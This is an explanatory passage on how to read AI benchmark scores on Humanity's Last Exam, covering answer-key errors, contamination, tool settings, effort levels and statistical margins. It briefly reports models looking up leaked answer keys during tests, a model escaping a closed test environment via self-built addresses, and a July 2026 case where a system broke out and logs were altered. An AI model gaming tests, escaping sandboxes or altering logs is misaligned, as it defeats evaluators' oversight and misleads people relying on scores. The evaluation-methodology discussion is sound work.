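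If examiners tend to reuse old cases with small changes, a chatbot that finds a medical exam's answers online may also do better on next year's exam, without doing better with patients. A company could then fairly use the score to predict exam results, but not to recommend the chatbot to doctors.

### When the official answer is wrong

Copying can also earn marks for wrong answers. HLE has a question about speculative decoding, a technique in which one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each token. It asks for the expected acceptance rate when the same model does both jobs. The official answer was "less than 1", on the grounds that graphics chips introduce small numerical differences. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang et al., 2026) corrected this to exactly 1, because the acceptance rule compares two probabilities that are equal in theory. Under the old key, a chatbot that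 copied the official answer would score higher on this question than one that reasoned correctly.

Such errors seem to be common in HLE. Before the release, the organisers had students from leading US universities solve samples of 200 questions in full. They estimated that experts would disagree with 15.4% of the public answers. On a subset in biology, chemistry and health, the rate was about 18%, or 25% if a single expert's disagreement counted. The research organisation FutureHouse put the share of wrong or misleading answers in biology and chemistry at about 29%, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

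FutureHouse's figure may be too high because FutureHouse compared the answers with published literature. The HLE consortium points out that published work may not confirm an answer based on a contributor's own experiments, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option. But it acknowledges that its reviewers didn't have to check every solution in full.

Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 questions. They approved 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. Many of the revisions changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores. On the text-only questions where they changed the question or the answer, seven models gained 30 to 40 points, and GPT-5.2 rose from 14.4% to 52.5%. On the full text-only set, the gains were 8 to 12 points. If scores on the other questions stayed about the same, roughly a quarter of the text-only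 questions must have had a correction that affected scores.

Some of these gains may reflect the way the team looked for errors. They ran several leading models eight times on each question and treated strong disagreement with the key as a warning sign. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) describes how this kind of method biased another corrected benchmark. People reviewed only the items where a model's answer differed from the key, so every correction moved the key towards an answer that at least one model had given. HLE-Verified should have less of this bias, because experts screened the questions as well.

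Errors in an answer key limit the score a chatbot can earn by answering correctly. If 10 of 100 official answers are wrong, a chatbot that answers everything correctly scores 90%, while one that copies the key scores 100%. The HLE organisers expect models to reach such a "noise ceiling" eventually and plan a regularly updated version, HLE-Rolling, for researchers to move to.

Errors in the answer key can also help expose copying. If evaluators correct the key and regrade the saved replies, a chatbot that copied the old key should lose marks on the corrected questions, while one that reasoned well should gain them. A few lost marks are only weak evidence of copying, since a model can make the same mistake as the person who wrote the question.

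Copying can also hide mistakes in the answer key. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) checked a high-school statistics exam by looking for questions on which at most one model agreed with the official answer, and confirmed two errors among the 25 multiple-choice questions. If most of the models had found or memorised the key, they would have agreed with the wrong answers and the check would have missed both errors.

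### Practising on past papers

Angulo and colleagues imagine two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning through every question and the other by having seen the answer key. A third student might get the same score after practising on past papers for a month. Most people would call this fair, and the carry-over criterion explains why. The exam questions are new, so the practice helps only if the student has learned something that applies to them.

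It is fair for a student to study past papers before a new exam, and it is just as fair to train a model on old exam questions if the evaluator then tests it on new ones. But a public benchmark reuses questions that are already online, so a model trained on them has studied the exam itself. A chatbot with search is even less like the student, because it can open the past paper during the exam, whereas she has to remember what she learned from it.

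People and models may also differ in how well they can answer variations of a question once they have learned its answer. Bean and colleagues note that exams for people seldom repeat a question in different words, whereas small changes in wording can affect a language model's answers. An examiner can reasonably assume that a student who diagnoses the vegan patient at 30 would also diagnose her at 40, but an evaluator has to check whether a model would.

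Practice can also teach a pattern that works only on exams. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics competition that bans calculators and uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on it wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers. Angulo and colleagues cite a 2024 study of models that did well on newly written word problems but often failed when the researchers changed the names or numbers or added an irrelevant clause. Newer models may cope better with such changes. But a model that has practised on thousands of exam questions could still have an advantage that doesn't carry over to patients, even if it has never seen the answer key.

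## How should a published score on a public exam set be read?

A company usually publishes an exam score as a single number and puts the test details in a footnote or appendix. Those details determine what the score is evidence for, and some change the score more than leaked answers do.

HLE is a good example because companies report it both with and without tools. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a long report on the model's abilities and risks dated 1 September 2026, gives these scores:

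| Model | Without tools | With tools | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 points |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8% | 63.8% | 6.0 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Left blank | Left blank | |

Anthropic has since released stronger models. It published the card for Opus 5.5 three weeks later, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November.

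The table can't show whether Fable 5.1 beats OpenAI's model on HLE, because Anthropic left OpenAI's cells blank. Anthropic takes its competitors' scores from their own reports or from public leaderboards. A reader who fills the gap from a leaderboard can easily pick a score measured without tools. Zoom says it created its *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* because the official leaderboard and many others exclude tools. About four points of Fable 5.1's 65.0% come from its tools, so comparing it with a rival's score from one of those leaderboards would favor Fable 5.1 by that amount.

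### What "with tools" meant

For the second column, Fable 5.1 could search the web, open pages, run code and write programs that used these tools, so the 4.1-point gain includes any benefit from calculation as well as search. The benefit from calculation could be large on a mathematics question. Looked-up answers can account for at most 4.1 points, unless the tools also made the model lose marks on other questions.

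Anthropic let the model open only addresses that had already appeared in its search results or on pages it had read. Anthropic added this rule after internal tests showed that a model could get outside the closed test environment by using addresses it had constructed itself.

The search and page-reading tools also excluded everything on a blocklist, which the card prints in full. Its 73 entries show how far HLE's questions have spread since Han and colleagues blocked a single site in 2025. Besides Hugging Face, the list covers several sites that mirror it, a Chinese site for sharing datasets, homework sites, web archives and code search engines. It also covers services that display other websites' pages under their own address, such as Google's page translator, because a model could otherwise read a blocked page through them. Other entries block only single pages or parts of a site, including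 the journal article about HLE, two posts on X and part of the shopping site AliExpress. Anthropic probably added the AliExpress entry after finding it in a log, since it would have been hard to anticipate.

Even a list this long will miss new copies, so Anthropic also had Claude Opus 5 review every log. Anthropic then marked confirmed lookups as wrong. An earlier Claude model had done the same review for Opus 4.6.

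The card's account of the HLE test doesn't give the number of cases or identify who confirmed them. With the number, a reader could calculate the most that the correction could have lowered the score, and judge how much the blocklist had let through. Each question is worth 0.04 points, so if Anthropic had marked 25 answers wrong, the score would have fallen by at most 1 point.

### Which scores can stand side by side?

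Anthropic has published the same kind of HLE score for several models this year, but it kept changing the test. The settings for Claude Mythos Preview in this table come from a GitHub summary of its system card, and the other two columns come from Anthropic's own system cards.

| | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with tools | 53.0% | 64.7% | 65.0% |
| Token limit per question | 3 million | 3 million | 1 million |
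| Could condense earlier work to make room | Yes | Yes | No |
| Model that marked the answers | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 |
| Model that reviewed the logs | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 5 |

Fable 5.1's lead of 0.3 points over Mythos Preview means very little, because Fable 5.1 had a third of Mythos Preview's token limit and a different log reviewer. With equal limits, the lead might have been larger. Fable 5.1's 12-point lead over Opus 4.6 is much safer evidence of progress, since Opus 4.6 scored lower despite a higher token limit.

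Even scores in a single table may come from different tests. For OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Anthropic says it reran the older models under the same conditions. It doesn't say this for HLE, and it refers readers to the Opus 5 card for how it tested earlier models. The Fable 5.1, Fable 5 and Opus 5 scores can probably be compared roughly, but a one-point gap could come from a change in the test.

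The amount of effort a model may spend on each question can matter far more than that. AllThings.How, a technology site, lists Claude Opus 4.7's HLE scores at five effort settings:

| Effort | HLE score |
|---|---|
| Low | 43.0% |
| Medium | 48.4% |
| High | 53.2% |
| Extra high | 55.4% |
| Maximum | 54.7% |

The same model scored 12.4 points higher at the best setting than at the lowest. That is about 25 times the half point that leaked answers probably added to the HLE scores of Perplexity's agents. A company that tests its own model at a high setting and a rival's at a low one can create a large lead without any leaked answers.

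A score also depends on how the model receives the material. On OfficeQA Pro, a test of reading old US Treasury documents, Mythos 5 scored 67.1% when Anthropic supplied the documents as extracted text. Fable 5, which is the same underlying model with stricter safeguards, scored 57.9% when the data company Databricks had it read the pages as images.

Those safeguards can also change an exam score, because Fable models refuse some questions about biology and computer security. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that in outside testing Fable 5 refused 9% of the HLE questions and scored 53%. Anthropic reports 57.8% without tools. If the refused questions received no credit, Fable 5 got about 58% of the others right, and refusals explain the whole gap. But in some of the outside results, an older Claude model answered the questions that Fable 5 refused.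 If those answers counted toward the 53%, Fable 5 did somewhat worse on the questions it answered itself than Anthropic's figure suggests.

Readers also need to check which version of a benchmark was used. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, now lists HLE among its legacy evaluations in its methodology, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, and uses a set called HLE-Diamond in its main index. An HLE-Diamond score can't be compared with a score on all 2,500 questions, just as a GPQA Diamond score can't be compared with one on the full GPQA. The same goes for scores on HLE's text-only questions or on the corrected version from Zhai and colleagues.

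### A correction of a quarter of a point

When a company finds after publication that its model looked up answers, the new score depends on how the company corrects for it. Anthropic corrected its system card for Opus 4.6 a month after releasing it. In the BrowseComp test with several copies of Claude working together, Claude still answered 8 of the 11 flagged questions correctly in a rerun without the leaks, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

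On 1,266 questions, that is a change from 1,099 correct answers to 1,096. For the best run with a single copy of the model, Anthropic used a simpler correction. It marked the three newly flagged answers as wrong without running the questions again. Applying that rule to the 11 questions would have given a different result:

| Treatment of the 11 questions | Correct answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
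| No correction | 1,099 | 86.81% |
| Run again with the leaks removed | 1,096 | 86.57% |
| All marked wrong | 1,088 | 85.94% |

Marking all 11 answers wrong is too harsh here, as it was for ERNIE, because the system could answer eight of them without the leak. But doing so gives a useful lower limit on the score and takes no extra work.

However, Anthropic used different rules to correct the two scores in its comparison. By its corrected figures, the team of copies beat the single copy by 2.8 points. If it had marked all the flagged answers wrong in both tests, the lead would have been 2.2 points, so more than half a point of the lead depends on the correction rule.

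The card also says that Anthropic rechecked only the best single-copy run. The scores it had published for other settings, including lower token limits, may still contain a few looked-up answers. Anyone who quotes a score from a system card should look for a list of later changes, because news articles written at the release will have the old number.

### Leaks and chance

A correction of 0.24 points looks trivial beside the uncertainty that comes from using a limited number of questions. A different set of 2,500 questions, equally hard and written by the same people, would have given Fable 5.1 a slightly different score. The usual formula for the 95% margin is

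margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. For a score of 65% on 2,500 questions,

margin = 1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 2,500) ≈ 0.019

or about 1.9 points either way. With only two total scores to go on, a reader would want a gap of about 2.6 points before concluding that one model is better.

Two models can be compared more precisely when they take the same exam, because questions that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference. With tools, Fable 5.1 beat Fable 5 by 1.2 points, or 30 questions. Suppose each model took the exam once and they disagreed on 250 questions, with Fable 5.1 alone right on 140 and Fable 5 alone right on 110. The margin of error on the difference would be about 1.2 points, roughly equal to the lead, so the result would be borderline. If they disagreed on 500 questions, the margin would be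 about 1.8 points, and chance could easily explain the lead. A reader needs the results for each question, not just the totals, to know which case applies.

Running an exam several times removes only some of the uncertainty in its score. Anthropic's standard practice is to average five runs, which evens out lucky and unlucky attempts at the same questions but doesn't add new ones. In the card's results for Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 research tasks, the standard error (about half of the 95% margin) was still 3.5 to 4.5 points, even though Anthropic ran each task at least ten times for each model. A given model solved about two-thirds of the tasks either at least 80% or at most 20% of the time, so most of the uncertainty came from which tasks were in the set.

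Half a point of inflation could therefore matter to a ranking on HLE only when the gap between two models is close to the margin of error. The order of two models half a point apart is uncertain even without inflation, and taking half a point off a five-point lead doesn't change the order.

But inflation is a bias, so it doesn't shrink with more data. A benchmark of 35,000 questions would have a margin of error of about half a point. If the same share of its answers leaked, the score would still be half a point too high, an error as large as the margin. Averaging more runs wouldn't remove the inflation either, because the leaked pages would be available in every run.

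When two chatbots find the same leaked answers and gain equally from them, the bias roughly cancels when their scores are compared. It remains in any comparison with a human expert, an unpublished exam or a model that couldn't search. The bias can be much larger than half a point. ERNIE's memorization of GPQA, for example, probably added about 9 points. A published margin of error doesn't account for this bias because it measures only the effect of chance.

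### A form for the missing details

The disclosure form from Angulo and colleagues rests on the argument that a score depends on at least five things: the system, the software that runs the test, the effort allowed, the questions sampled and the state of contamination. Companies typically publish only the model's name and the result. The form has four fields:

- **Strata.** The results for separate groups of questions, such as subjects, as well as the total.
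- **Elicitation budget.** How much effort the system could spend on the test, for example the number of tokens or attempts.
- **Contamination controls.** What the evaluator did about each of their five types of contamination, from test questions in the training data to answers found during the run.
- **Regeneration.** Whether the evaluator also tested the system on freshly generated versions of the questions.

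An evaluator may write "unknown" in any field. This is sensible because an outsider who tests a commercial model usually can't know what was in its training data, and a form that required an answer would encourage guesses. Angulo and colleagues also publish a machine-readable version and a program that checks whether an entry is complete.

An instruction to the model does not count as a control on the form. Telling a chatbot not to look for the answer key may well help, but an evaluator who relies on that is trusting the system under test to obey. Blocking sites and reading the logs depend less on its obedience. Logs can also be unreliable, though. Angulo and colleagues mention an investigated case from July 2026 in which a system had broken out of its test environment and the logs turned out to have been altered.

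One review of what evaluators disclose covered 41 documents, 21 from seven organisations and 20 research papers about evaluation. The reviewers fixed their method in advance and gave the coding to two outside readers. Only 13% of the documents reported the elicitation budget, and none addressed all five types of contamination. By that standard, Anthropic's HLE notes are unusually informative, because they give the token limit, the effort setting and the whole blocklist.

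The two coders often disagreed, so the exact percentages deserve caution. Angulo and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 1 when two people agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Across 29 documents, kappa for the different items ranged from 0.00 to 0.35, with a median of 0.21. When a single coder repeated the work, kappa between the two attempts was 0.84. The coders were each fairly consistent, but they read the instructions differently.

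Some of the low kappa values may understate how well the coders agreed. Suppose both coders say that 25 of 29 documents don't report the budget, and each finds it in a different two of the remaining four. They agree on 86% of the documents, yet kappa is slightly below zero, because two people who both say "not reported" almost every time will agree that often by chance. Angulo and colleagues therefore set a second threshold in advance that allows for one answer being much more common than the others. Of the five items on which no single answer dominated, three passed it. The two that failed were the reporting of strata and the handling of answers found during the test.

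That second failure matters most for chatbots with search. If two careful readers can't agree on whether a document deals with looked-up answers, an ordinary reader can't be expected to tell. Clearer instructions about when an item applies could fix much of the disagreement. The main finding, that evaluators rarely report how much effort they allowed, is probably right even if the true figure isn't 13%.

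### Questions to put to a score

Here are seven questions to ask about any score on a public exam, with the answers for Fable 5.1's 65.0% on HLE.

1. **Which questions did the model answer?** It took HLE's public set of 2,500, so the score shouldn't be compared with results on HLE-Diamond, the text-only questions or a corrected version.

2. **What could it use, and for how long?** It had web search and code, at most a million tokens per question, and no way to condense its earlier work. A rival's score is comparable only if its tools and limits were similar.

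3. **Could it have learned the answers in training?** Yes. The model's knowledge runs to June 2026, about 17 months after HLE became public, and the card's HLE notes describe no check for this. The right entry on the form would be "unknown". Memorised answers could be one reason why tools added less for Fable 5.1 than for the other two Claude models, but greater real knowledge would have the same effect.

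4. **Could it have looked the answers up?** The blocklist and the review of every log make this much less likely to have mattered. Any remaining effect is probably small, although the number of confirmed cases would be better evidence than the description of the method.

5. **How did the evaluator count awkward cases?** Anthropic marked confirmed lookups as wrong, which can only lower the score. The HLE notes don't explain how it counted questions that the safeguards blocked. Given that Fable 5 refused 9% of HLE in an outside test, this could matter more than the lookups.

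6. **Is the lead larger than chance would produce?** The 1.2 points over Fable 5 may not be. The 12 points over Opus 4.6 are.

7. **What is someone using the score to claim?** It is good evidence that Fable 5.1, with the web and a computer, can answer well over half of a set of very hard academic questions. It is weaker evidence about new questions of the same kind, because the answers to these have been public for so long. It can't show that the model is better than GPT-5.6 Sol, for which the table has no score.
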